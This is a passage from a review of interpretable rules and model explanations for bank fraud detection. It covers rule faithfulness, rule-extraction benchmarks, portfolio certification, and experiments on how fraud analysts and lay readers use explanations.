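Two precise anchors can contradict each other. If the invented rule's 40 exceptions are all purchases at shops the cardholder visits every week, a second anchor might be "if the cardholder visits the shop every week, pass". Both rules could have a precision above 95% but give opposite predictions for all 40 payments. An analyst who had seen only the first rule would expect the model to flag them.

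The percentages are of pairs of rules, not people. The solver ruled out impossible values of a single feature, such as a length that is both 17 and above 30, but it had no information about which combinations of features occur in practice. Some of the contradictions may therefore concern cases that never arise.

Siala and colleagues suggest that more accurate models tend to have fewer contradictory anchors, although the loan data fit this poorly. Logistic regression was almost as accurate there as the random forest (83.5% against 83.6% on test data), but its anchors contradicted each other about eight times as often.

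### What simplification costs

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured faithfulness and predictive performance on the same rules. They began with a model that is already a single equation,

z = α × x₁^β₁ × x₂^β₂ × … × x_m^β_m

where the x's are the features, and α and the powers β are fitted to the data. A higher z means a higher estimated risk. They then simplified it in four ways:

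- The *pruned equation* keeps only the features with the largest powers.
- The *directional rule* also replaces each remaining power with +1 or −1.
- The *scorecard* turns each remaining feature into a yes/no condition worth one to five points.
- The *tally* counts how many of those conditions hold.

They measured performance by PR-AUC, which averages the fraud rate among flagged cases over all possible cut-offs. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the overall fraud rate. They measured faithfulness by rank correlation, which is 1 if the simplified version puts all cases in the same order as the full equation and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table gives PR-AUC, with the rank correlation in brackets.

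| Dataset and share of positive cases | Full | Pruned | Directional | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card fraud, 0.17% | 0.677 | 0.675 (0.698) | 0.621 (0.614) | 0.018 (0.259) | 0.017 (0.406) |
| Account fraud, 9.4% | 0.647 | 0.647 (0.845) | 0.639 (0.831) | 0.333 (0.670) | 0.291 (0.656) |
| Loan default, 10.1% | 0.886 | 0.885 (0.846) | 0.642 (0.568) | 0.329 (0.206) | 0.300 (0.196) |
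| Credit card default, 22.1% | 0.380 | 0.377 (0.820) | 0.381 (0.744) | 0.303 (0.375) | 0.334 (0.530) |

Pruning the card-fraud equation from 30 features to three lowered its PR-AUC by only 0.002, but it reversed the order of roughly 15% of pairs of payments. Both results are possible because about 99.7% of the pairs in these data consist of two legitimate payments, and swapping those makes no difference to fraud detection.

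Yes/no conditions reduced PR-AUC far more, from 0.675 to 0.018 on card fraud. Lumadjeng and colleagues point out that the features in this dataset are anonymised mathematical components, which suit such conditions badly. Anonymisation is not the whole explanation, because PR-AUC also fell from 0.885 to 0.329 on the loan data, which have named features. The thresholds also matter, because the researchers fixed each one at the feature's median, so about half of all payments meet each condition. If three such conditions are independent, an eighth of all payments meet all three. Even if every fraud were in that eighth, its fraud rate would be only 0.17% / 12.5% ≈ 1.4%, which is close to the measured PR-AUC. By contrast, only 0.8% of payments at the invented bank meet the condition "five or more payments in an hour". The experiment therefore shows the effect of median thresholds and not of threshold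 rules in general, as Lumadjeng and colleagues acknowledge.

Simplifying a model can also make a feature with almost no effect decisive. In one of the account-fraud equations, the number of accounts sharing an IP address has an exponent of 0.56, and the customer's sex has an exponent of 0.01. Moving from the lowest to the highest value multiplies z by about 48 for the IP count but only by about 1.07 for sex. The tally treats both as full conditions and flags a customer only if all four of its conditions hold, so it can never flag anyone whose sex indicator is 0. Readers in the same paper found the tally easier to understand than the equation.

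For the directional rule, Lumadjeng and colleagues could predict the loss of faithfulness before testing it. They calculate the correlation ρ between the logarithms of the two scores from the fitted powers and the training data, then convert it to a rank correlation:

τ = (2/π) × arcsin(ρ)

On card fraud, the formula converts ρ = 0.821 to a rank correlation of 0.61, which matches the measured value. The formula failed on account fraud, where the main features are small whole numbers and many cases tie. One model fitted to that data had a ρ of 0.973 but a rank correlation of only 0.440. Hourly payment counts are also small whole numbers, so a bank should measure the agreement directly.

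Obregon tested RCProb and other methods that simplify differently, by reducing an ensemble to a short list of rules. These are the averages for random forests over 23 general datasets. Fidelity is the share of test cases on which the rules and the forest agree, and F1 is averaged over the outcomes.

| Model | Rules | Fidelity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forest | – | – | 0.851 |
| RuleCOSI+ (RCProb's predecessor) | 35.8 | 90.9% | 0.834 |
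| RCProb | 20.0 | 91.6% | 0.828 |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 88.2% | 0.778 |
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 76.2% | 0.545 |

RCProb typically needed 38.7% fewer rules than RuleCOSI+ without a measurable loss of fidelity, but its rules were longer, averaging 4.4 conditions instead of 3.4. With boosted trees, it again needed about 38% fewer rules. Fidelity fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant after Obregon corrected for testing 12 outcomes. Shortening the list too far hurt performance considerably, as with DefragTrees, which produced only three rules.

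RCProb's clearest improvement over RuleCOSI+ was in the probabilities attached to the rules. RuleCOSI+ assigned a probability of exactly 100% to more than 70% of its rules, while RCProb assigned it to none. In one medical example, both methods produced the same rule from 33 training patients who all had the same outcome. RuleCOSI+ gave the rule a probability of 100% and RCProb gave it 95.6%. Six of the seven new patients who met the rule had the predicted outcome.

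### Catching fraud with short rule lists

RIFF, Martins and colleagues' method for selecting operating rules from trees, needs a different test because its rules do not explain a model. The researchers measured the share of frauds the rules caught while wrongly flagging 1% of honest cases, using a million synthetic bank account applications and 3.5 million real payments from a private source. They compared the rules with a complex model built with LightGBM, a boosted-tree program common in fraud detection. CART grows a single tree, FIGS adds up the scores of several small trees, and FIGU is Martins and colleagues' variant of FIGS.

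| Method | Account fraud caught | Payment fraud caught | Rules for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 25.2% | 53.1% | – |
| Expert-tuned rules | – | 15.8% | 13.0 |
| CART tree | 16.0% | 31.5% | – |
| RIFF rules from CART | 18.4% | 36.2% | 17.8 |
| FIGS trees | 21.0% | 39.4% | – |
| RIFF rules from FIGS | 15.8% | 31.1% | 9.2 |
| RIFF rules from FIGU | 15.5% | 38.2% | 3.4 |

RIFF improved on the CART trees but did worse than the FIGS trees. Each leaf in FIGS contributes only part of a score, and RIFF discards the sum when it turns each leaf into a separate rule. The gain over CART is clear for account fraud but less certain for payments, because the CART result there had a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across the five runs.

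All the RIFF lists caught at least about twice as much payment fraud as the expert-tuned rules, and one did so with three or four rules instead of 13. This is good evidence that searching the data can produce better rules than hand-tuning. The comparison somewhat favours RIFF, because RIFF was optimised for the same measure used in the test, while the experts may also have had other goals, such as stopping the largest losses.

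### Rules that look better than they are

A bank that tries many combinations of rules and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how well that combination works. In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) studied this with 6,400 artificial datasets. Each portfolio contains up to four rules and flags any payment that meets at least one of them. Ten candidate rules give 385 possible portfolios. The client sets a minimum, for example that 60% of flagged payments must be fraudulent.

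One approach is to pick the best portfolio that meets the 60% minimum fraud rate on past data. The alternative, which Pande and Zeng call certification, requires a cautious lower estimate of the fraud rate to meet that minimum. Say a portfolio flags 100 payments in the test sample, of which 75 are fraudulent. If the bank had tested only this portfolio, it could be 95% confident that the true fraud rate is at least about 67%. If it tested 385 portfolios, it would have to account for the greater chance that one scored well by luck. The lower estimate at the same confidence level then falls to about 57%, and the portfolio fails the requirement.

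Some datasets simulated changing conditions by making the scores less informative in the later test period. With certification, the share of deployed portfolios that missed their minimum was 29.1 percentage points lower on average than with the simple approach. But the bank would have deployed a portfolio 31.7 percentage points less often, because in many datasets no portfolio passed. In one group of datasets, where the minimum fraud rate was 75%, the bank would have deployed a portfolio in 94% of cases with the simple approach, and only 30% of those portfolios would have met the minimum later. With certification, those figures were 24% and 96%.

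Certification guarantees performance only if later payments resemble the test sample. In one group of datasets arranged by month, about 30% of certified portfolios missed a 60% minimum. A larger sample does not solve this. Using all the validation data instead of half allowed more deployments, but the share of deployed portfolios that missed the minimum rose by an average of 3.1 percentage points.

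Portfolios also fell short in a separate test without any shift, where the simple approach missed the minimum in 20.6% of cases with 1,500 validation records and in 4.5% with 150,000. So if a new rule does worse in its first month than it did in testing, the bank may have picked a rule that tested well by chance, and fraudsters may not have adapted.

Pande and Zeng also tried their method on the public set of synthetic account applications that Martins and colleagues used. Their trees produced only five candidate rules. The selected portfolios caught less than 1% of fraud and flagged under 0.02% of honest applicants, well below the 5% allowed. RIFF's rules from CART caught 18.4% of fraud while flagging 1% of honest applicants. The time periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the training samples. Martins and colleagues raised the share of fraud in their training sample to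 30%, which makes it easier for a tree to find groups that are mostly fraudulent.

### From test data to a bank's own payments

Rules with the same detection rates as in a benchmark produce a smaller share of correct flags where fraud is rarer. In Martins and colleagues' payment data, 7% of cases are fraudulent. At that rate, a million payments include 70,000 frauds. Rules that flag 38.2% of frauds and 1% of honest payments would flag 26,740 frauds and 9,300 honest payments, so about 74% of the flags would be correct. At the invented bank, where 0.2% of payments are fraudulent, the same rates would flag 764 frauds and 9,980 honest payments. Only about 7% of those flags would be correct, and the total would be more than twice the 5,000 payments that the bank flags now.

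The experiment's sample sizes do not transfer to the invented bank either, because fraud is much rarer there. The 1,500 validation records in Pande and Zeng's experiment contained roughly 45 to 105 frauds, depending on the setting. The same number of payments at the bank would contain about three.

Public data also leave out much of what makes fraud difficult to detect. The meanings of the features in the card-fraud dataset are not public, so nobody can use it to test a rule such as "five or more payments in an hour". Synthetic data contain only the patterns their makers put in or copied from a source. Pande and Zeng designed their own generators without fitting them to real payments, and they did not model criminals who adapt, labels that arrive late or outcomes that remain unknown because the bank declined the payment. Their experiments are good evidence about the effects of selecting rules,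 because those effects follow from statistics, but they provide no estimate of how fast a rule would decay at a particular bank.

Private data can avoid some of these problems, but other researchers cannot repeat tests that use it. A bank has to finalize its own rules and then run them on later payments to learn how they perform.

### Explaining a complex model or using readable rules

Siala and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than complex models that need separate explanations. If a short list of rules makes the decision, the rules don't have to imitate another model, so fidelity is not a concern.

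Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, objects that readable models need explanations too. He equates interpretability with explanations that contain no unnecessary conditions, and decision trees often fail that test. For example, a tree might first check whether the device is new and then, on both branches, flag any payment if the hourly payment count is five or more. The path for a flagged payment from a new device would read "new device and five or more payments", although the device made no difference. Siala and colleagues examined 196 classification trees from a popular program and found that 175 contained conditions that could be removed without changing any prediction. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant.

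Rules in the same set can also contradict each other. In the rule sets from one program, about half of the pairs of rules with different outputs could apply to the same case. In those from another program, which combines many overlapping rules by design, nearly all such pairs could. When two rules conflict, neither explains the result by itself, and the user has to know how the program resolves the conflict.

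These are serious defects, but people can avoid or repair them. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule is sufficient for its output if no rule with a different output can apply to the same case. RIFF's lists meet this requirement because every rule in them flags payments, so a payment that meets one rule will be flagged whatever its other features are. A rule may still contain a redundant condition, but a solver can find it. Marques-Silva acknowledges that such exact methods struggle with complex models, which is a reason to prefer small ones.

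The stronger argument for complex models is that they catch more fraud. In Martins and colleagues' test, LightGBM caught 53.1% of payment fraud, compared with 38.2% for the best RIFF list. At those rates, LightGBM would catch 1,062 of the invented bank's 2,000 frauds and the RIFF list would catch 764, with the same number of false alarms. On a small credit card default dataset, however, RIFF's rules caught more than LightGBM did (13.9% against 8.4%).

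It makes less sense to train a complex model, extract rules from it and use the rules to make decisions. In Obregon's tests, RCProb's rules for random forests had an F1 of 0.828, the same as an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the data. RCProb gave much better probabilities, which is a reason to use it if the bank needs them. Otherwise, the bank would lose the forest's extra accuracy without getting better decisions than a simple tree's.

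Many institutions rely on rules alone, according to Martins and colleagues, while others use them alongside a model. A bank with both could let a short list of rules decline payments automatically and send other payments with high model scores to analysts. The reason for each automatic decline would be exact. The explanations for the payments sent to analysts would still be approximate, but an analyst would examine each one before the bank decided what to do.

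## Experiments with fraud analysts and other readers

Two experiments have measured how professional fraud analysts decide on real payments with and without explanations of the fraud score. Both tested feature attributions rather than rules. The analysts saw the six features that had raised or lowered the score most, but no thresholds or figure for how often such payments are fraudulent.

Some of the findings may carry over to rules, because a rule also adds text to a screen that already shows the payment's details and score. It takes time to read and may make an analyst more confident without improving the decision. Other findings may not apply, since a rule with three conditions is quicker to read than a list of six features, although rules for payments in the review band tend to be long. A rule can also come with a fraud rate, which a list of contributions lacks.

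### A first test in which half the payments were fraudulent

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, worked with three analysts who already used the fraud detection system. The researchers selected 1,300 payments to an online retailer from the review band of its live model, choosing them so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment data, such as the shipping address and the time since the last transaction. The second stage added the fraud score, and the third added an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

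| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

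The analysts were most accurate (62%) but slowest with the data alone. The score saved them about 15 seconds per payment, but their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. With explanations, they seem to have recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. However, none of the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant, so they could be due to chance. Even the drop from 62% to 51% had a p-value of 0.08, which is significant at the researchers' threshold of 0.10 but not at the usual 0.05.

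The score may not have helped partly because all these payments had middling scores. Jesus and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty about such payments explains the lower accuracy. The balanced sample probably made the task harder too. Most payments in a real review band are legitimate, so experienced analysts approve most of them, and they miss a lot of fraud if they do the same in a sample that is half fraud. The analysts caught at most 36% of the fraud in any condition.

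The analysts agreed with each other most when they saw LIME's explanations. On payments that all three reviewed, pairs of analysts made the same decision 84.6% of the time with LIME, 76.7% with the data alone and 63.3% with the score alone. LIME's explanations were also the most repetitive. They used only 34 of the model's 111 features, compared with 107 for TreeInterpreter, and one feature appeared in 89.7% of them. All three analysts reviewed only a small number of the same payments, so the agreement figures are rough. But a bank that explains its flags with a short list of rules would also show analysts the same few texts repeatedly, and it should not take agreement among the analysts as evidence that they are right.

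### The same task at the real fraud rate

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts, the same merchant and the same explanation methods. This time, 15% of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate in that review band. Each condition had 500 payments. The analysts could approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

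Two new conditions tested whether the content of an explanation mattered. "Random" explanations listed features picked at random, and "irrelevant" ones listed details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the IP address.

#### Measuring mistakes in money

Amarasinghe and colleagues judged the decisions mainly by "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through mistakes as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned:

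regret = (Σ over declined honest payments of (β + δλ)v + Σ over missed frauds of αv) / Σ over all honest payments of (1 + λ)v

Here v is the value of a payment and λ is the customer's expected future spending, as a multiple of v. A customer whose payment is declined may pay another way, so the merchant loses the sale with probability β and the customer's future spending with probability δ. A missed fraud costs the merchant α times its value, including card-processing charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

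The researchers set α to 3, β to 0.5, δ to 0.1 and λ to 3. Declining an honest payment then costs 0.8 times its value (0.5 + 0.1 × 3), while missing a fraud costs 3 times its value, nearly four times as much.

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, 15 of them fraudulent, and misses 8 frauds and declines 10 honest payments. The regret is

(8 × $300 + 10 × $80) / (85 × $400) = $3,200 / $34,000 ≈ 9.4%

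and the accuracy is 82%. An analyst who approved all 100 payments would have an accuracy of 85%, but the regret would rise to $4,500 / $34,000, or 13.2%. At the real fraud rate, accuracy can therefore favour the more expensive way of working.

Some of the values are rough. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the merchant's data how often customers with a declined payment completed the purchase some other way, so they assumed that half do. They set the cost of missed fraud after talking to the analysts.

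#### Faster with the score, slower with explanations

| What the analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
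| With random explanations | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

The score cut the average decision time from 79.2 to 51.3 seconds. It also raised accuracy, mainly because analysts declined fewer legitimate payments. They caught about the same share of fraud as before, so regret barely changed.

Most of the time saved probably came from fewer escalations. Amarasinghe and colleagues treat every escalated payment as correctly decided but add ten minutes for the senior analyst's work. If the averages in the table include those ten minutes, as their method implies, the fall in escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved (0.037 × 600). The analysts themselves would then have read and decided only about 6 seconds faster.

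Explanations again slowed the analysts. Compared with the score alone, SHAP added 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter added 14, and both increases were statistically significant. None of the three methods measurably improved regret, accuracy or the share of fraud caught, and the results with random and irrelevant explanations were similar.

The analysts noticed when explanations were random or irrelevant and rated the information on the screen much lower, even though it still included the data and the score. But their decisions were about as good as with real explanations, which suggests that they did not rely much on either kind.

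Genuine explanations raised the analysts' confidence. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. LIME also had the highest regret, though the difference could be due to chance. The analysts rated LIME best for the quality of information, but the same three analysts had liked it least in the first experiment. A bank that chose explanations by asking analysts which they preferred could therefore get a different answer each time, without improving their decisions.

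#### Weaknesses of the two experiments

With only three analysts, neither experiment can show whether novices would benefit more than experts. These three were the only analysts available to Amarasinghe and colleagues for that work.

The conditions also ran in a fixed order, from data alone to the score and then to the explanations. Some of the improvement after the first stage may therefore come from practice. Practice should have made the analysts faster, so it does not explain why they became slower with explanations. It also complicates the comparison between SHAP, which came first among the explanations, and the random and irrelevant ones, which came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations by then.

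Each condition in the second experiment contained only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and about 39% with explanations, but with so few frauds, a difference between two conditions would have to reach about 13 percentage points to be significant even at the 0.10 level. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that explanations made the analysts miss more fraud, or that they helped a little.

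Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy between the two experiments to design choices such as the fraud rate. But they changed several things at once, and the analysts had more practice the second time, so the cause is uncertain. In both experiments, analysts were slowest with the data alone, and adding an explanation to the score did not significantly improve their decisions.

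In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they used the explanations to find parts of the data worth checking. Another stopped using them when they did not make sense, and the third checked them carefully against the data. The analysts also wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been for earlier payments. Feature attributions have no obvious measure of this, but a rule can be shown with the percentage of earlier payments meeting it that were fraudulent, such as 30% for the invented three-condition rule. A new experiment would have to test whether this improves decisions.

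### Tests with actual rules

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have given threshold rules to fraud or money-laundering analysts and measured their decisions. The closest is *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), in which 24 anti-money-laundering professionals reviewed two versions of explanations of suspicious cryptocurrency activity. One version listed features, and the other connected the evidence into a narrative path. The professionals rated the paths higher on every scale, including usefulness and ease of use. But they did not decide cases with known outcomes, and Amarasinghe and colleagues had already found that higher ratings can come without better decisions.

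Other recent work on financial crime also leaves the question open. In *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026) designed an experiment to measure how much people trust systems of differing accuracy and explainability after reading about them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports favourable comments from three analysts on machine-written narratives, but has no controlled comparison.

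Evidence about rules therefore comes from other readers and tasks. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, review an experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses to people with diabetes and explained them with rules. The rules helped people identify the decisive feature and made them feel they understood the system better. But people given rules were no better at predicting what the system would do than people given no explanations, and they tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong.

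The second finding is more serious for a fraud team. Analysts in the review band are there to catch the model's mistakes, so a rule that makes them more likely to accept a wrong prediction defeats the purpose of the review. The diabetes experiment does not show that this would happen with trained analysts, who have experience and much more information about each case.

In another experiment in the same review, people given sets of rules quickly and accurately predicted a system's output from its inputs. They were slower and less accurate, and found the task harder, when asked whether changing one input would change the output. A rule may therefore be a good guide to which payments the model flags but a poor guide to what would have happened with four payments instead of five. Even readers with the complete rules can make mistakes about such changes, and a fraud analyst usually has only one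 approximate rule.

Warren and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 127 volunteers and a simulated app that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In a training phase, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw the correct one with an explanation. One group read causal explanations ("John was over the limit because he drank 5 units"). Another read counterfactual explanations, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. A control group saw only a description of the result. Everyone then predicted new cases without help.

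Participants who read counterfactuals predicted more accurately than the control group but no more accurately than those who read causal explanations. They were still more satisfied and had more trust. All the groups had explanations or descriptions of the same simple system, so the extra trust did not reflect a better understanding of it.

People also understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more easily than explanations about quantities, such as body weight. Most conditions in fraud rules concern quantities. A bank could turn some into categories, for example by writing "new device" instead of "device first seen within the last 24 hours", but the reader would no longer know the cut-off. Quantities may be easier to understand in rules than in this experiment, because a rule gives the cut-off, while the experiment's explanations gave only individual values.

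*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) includes Anchors among six ways to display an explanation. The Anchors display showed a rule with its precision and examples of inputs that did and did not meet its conditions. The models in the study were biased, and better understanding of a display was associated with less trust. Less trust is the right response to a biased model, so a bank that judged its rules by how much trust they produced might choose the ones that analysts understood least.

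*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) collected comments on several explanation formats in a loan-decision task. Twelve participants called rule-based explanations useful and easy to understand, while eight called feature-based explanations helpful and six said the same of counterfactuals. Participants who saw counterfactuals also reported understanding the explanations less well than those who saw features. These opinions don't show whether rules led to better loan decisions.

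#### A 2026 survey of people who read simplified rules

Lumadjeng and colleagues also showed 36 people their simplified equations, which had lost varying amounts of predictive performance in the benchmark tests. Each person saw four versions of a loan-default model and four of an account-fraud model: the pruned equation, the directional rule, the scorecard and the tally. Between 92% and 100% of the answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. On both datasets, people rated the three simplified versions as easier to understand than the equation.

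Survey respondents also said which version they would prefer to use in practice. The results cover 34 of the 36, because two had neither of the professional backgrounds being compared.

| Version preferred | Finance and risk professionals (14) | AI researchers (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Pruned equation | 14% | 10% |

The groups are small. If all 14 finance professionals chose a version for both datasets, 57% is 16 of 28 choices. Still, the difference between the groups is large enough to suggest that developers should not choose a format for risk staff by asking other developers.

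People chose without seeing how well each version performed. In the benchmark tests, the scorecard and the tally ranked cases much worse than the directional rule on both datasets, so the AI researchers mostly preferred the weaker versions. They might have chosen differently if they had seen the test results.

Lumadjeng and colleagues describe the survey as exploratory and say it measured preferences rather than use in actual decisions. The comprehension questions were also fairly easy. Someone can know that having many accounts on one IP address raises the predicted risk and still be wrong about how much it matters or whether it causes fraud.

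### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Several experiments have tested those harder inferences. None used threshold rules, but someone reading a rule could make the same mistakes the participants made.

#### From a changed prediction to a cause

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to consider nine factors when advising a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Some factors, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise pay. Others, such as a penthouse apartment, are more likely to result from high pay, and some, such as an office plant, have little to do with it.

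One group learned nothing about an AI system. A second was told that a system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone then answered two main questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether people with the factor would be expected to earn more, and whether Tom should acquire it in the hope of a higher salary.

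People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either other group did. Their answers to the first question, about prediction, did not differ significantly from those of the group that knew only the system's prediction. The counterfactuals therefore seem to have changed beliefs about what would raise Tom's pay without changing beliefs about what predicts it. The effect was small and did not appear for the degree and the employment sector, which people already thought worth changing.

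A second experiment with 271 people tested a warning that AI systems learn correlations and that neither the factors nor the explanations show what causes a higher salary. With the warning, people who read counterfactuals recommended the changes less strongly, and their answers no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

The warning worked under favourable conditions. Participants read it on a separate page and again before the questions, and the study took under nine minutes. An analyst who sees the same sentence beside hundreds of alerts may soon stop reading it. In the second experiment, knowing the system's prediction made people recommend the changes somewhat more even without counterfactuals, so removing the explanations would not fully solve the problem.

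The statement "this payment would have passed if the device had been familiar" has the same form as the counterfactuals about Tom. A fraud manager could wrongly conclude from it that blocking new devices would prevent fraud, as in the earlier example of the taken-over accounts. A rule contains no explicit claim about what would happen if a condition changed, so it may encourage this inference less. Nobody appears to have compared the two formats on this point.

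Professionals can also give a displayed feature too much weight. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service, who used a model that predicted long-term unemployment. The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature that conflicted with their prior beliefs. Wan and colleagues argue that the conflict drew attention to that feature and away from other relevant ones, and led counsellors to treat it as more of a cause than it was. The study tested feature explanations, but a rule also shows only a few features. If a rule includes a new device as a condition, an analyst who thinks new devices are usually harmless might concentrate on disproving that condition and overlook a suspicious delivery address.

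#### From what an explanation shows to what it leaves out

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of a disease, in four formats: a chart of feature importance, a plot of how the prediction changed with two features, a counterfactual, and the model itself. For each explanation they judged two statements, one that the explanation settled and one that it left open, as true, false or impossible to infer.

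For example, the plot showed how changes in body mass index and glucose affected one person's prediction. People could use it to check whether raising glucose to 135 would change the result, but not whether these were the two most important of the seven features, because the plot held the other five constant.

On statements that the explanation settled, people answered correctly 85% of the time with the plot, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They did much worse on statements it left open, where the best result was 39%, with the counterfactual, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The other formats did significantly worse than that, including the two that people had found easiest to read.

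Confidence was also a poor indicator of accuracy. With the importance chart and the model itself, people who wrongly thought the explanation settled the open statement were more confident than those who recognised that it did not.

The format closest to a threshold rule was a decision-tree diagram, which about half of the participants saw as the "model itself". A full diagram is harder to read than the rule along a single path, so the 50% probably underestimates how well people would understand one short rule. Judging by the pattern in the other formats, a rule that is easier to read could also be easier to over-interpret.

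In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without formal machine-learning training to find out how such mistakes arise. Each saw a model's score for a credit-limit application with three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and curves that showed how the score would change as one feature varied. For each explanation, they answered the same four questions using only that explanation and described their reasoning. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

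People rarely said that the information was missing. They made assumptions about how the explanation worked and used them to produce an answer:

- Seven of the nine thought that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones for the original score. A counterfactual gives the smallest change that would alter the result, which can involve features that mattered little.
- Four used the SHAP chart to predict what would happen if a feature increased, although the chart only describes the contribution of its current value.
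- All nine judged the importance of features from the shape of the curves, and all nine assumed that the curves for one applicant would also apply to others.

Readers of a rule could make similar assumptions. A person who sees "five or more payments in an hour, spending over three times the daily average, and a new device" may think that the first condition matters most, that a payment would pass if there were only four in the hour, or that the same conditions explain the next flagged payment, but the rule supports none of these conclusions.

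Showing people more explanations did not reliably help. When the nine people saw all three together, some thought their mistake was confirmed by an explanation that seemed to support it. Others ignored the explanation they needed because they preferred a different one. A chatbot answered their questions with a more suitable explanation, but many of the mistakes remained because it did not say why the original explanation could not answer those questions.

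Next, 316 people took part in an online test of two improved chatbots. One told users when the explanation on the screen could not answer their question. The other did this too, and then provided an explanation that could. Afterwards, people judged new cases without the chatbot. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions for which they correctly chose "cannot tell from this explanation".

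| Help beforehand | SHAP chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explains limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that explains limits and adds a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With the SHAP chart, people also did better on the questions it could answer, scoring 67.6% without help and 80.4% with the fuller chatbot, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Both chatbot groups spent five to six minutes longer on the study than the group without help, so extra practice may explain some of their improvement. It does not explain why the group with the fuller chatbot did better than the group with the simpler one, since those two groups took about the same time.

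A bank could adapt this approach to rules. If an analyst asks whether four payments would have passed, the system could reply that the rule does not cover that case and then run the model on a realistic history with four payments. If the analyst asks how likely fraud is, it could give the rule's fraud rate instead of its precision. Analysts would also spend less time reading answers on request than reading a warning on every alert, which matters because explanations alone added as much as 16 seconds per payment.

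## Case reports and surveys from financial institutions

Reports from financial institutions cover real cases and the staff who have to act on them, which most experiments lack. But an institution usually introduces a model, its explanations and a new interface together, then reports what changed or what staff thought. Without a comparison group, such a report can seldom show that the explanations improved decisions. These reports are better evidence of failure, because one case is enough to show that something can go wrong.

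### Rules on an insurer's dashboard

Collaris, Vink and van Wijk built two dashboards for the team that investigates suspected sick-leave insurance fraud at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer (*Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, 2018). The team's model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each, and before the dashboards, the fraud experts had seen only the model's score for each policy.

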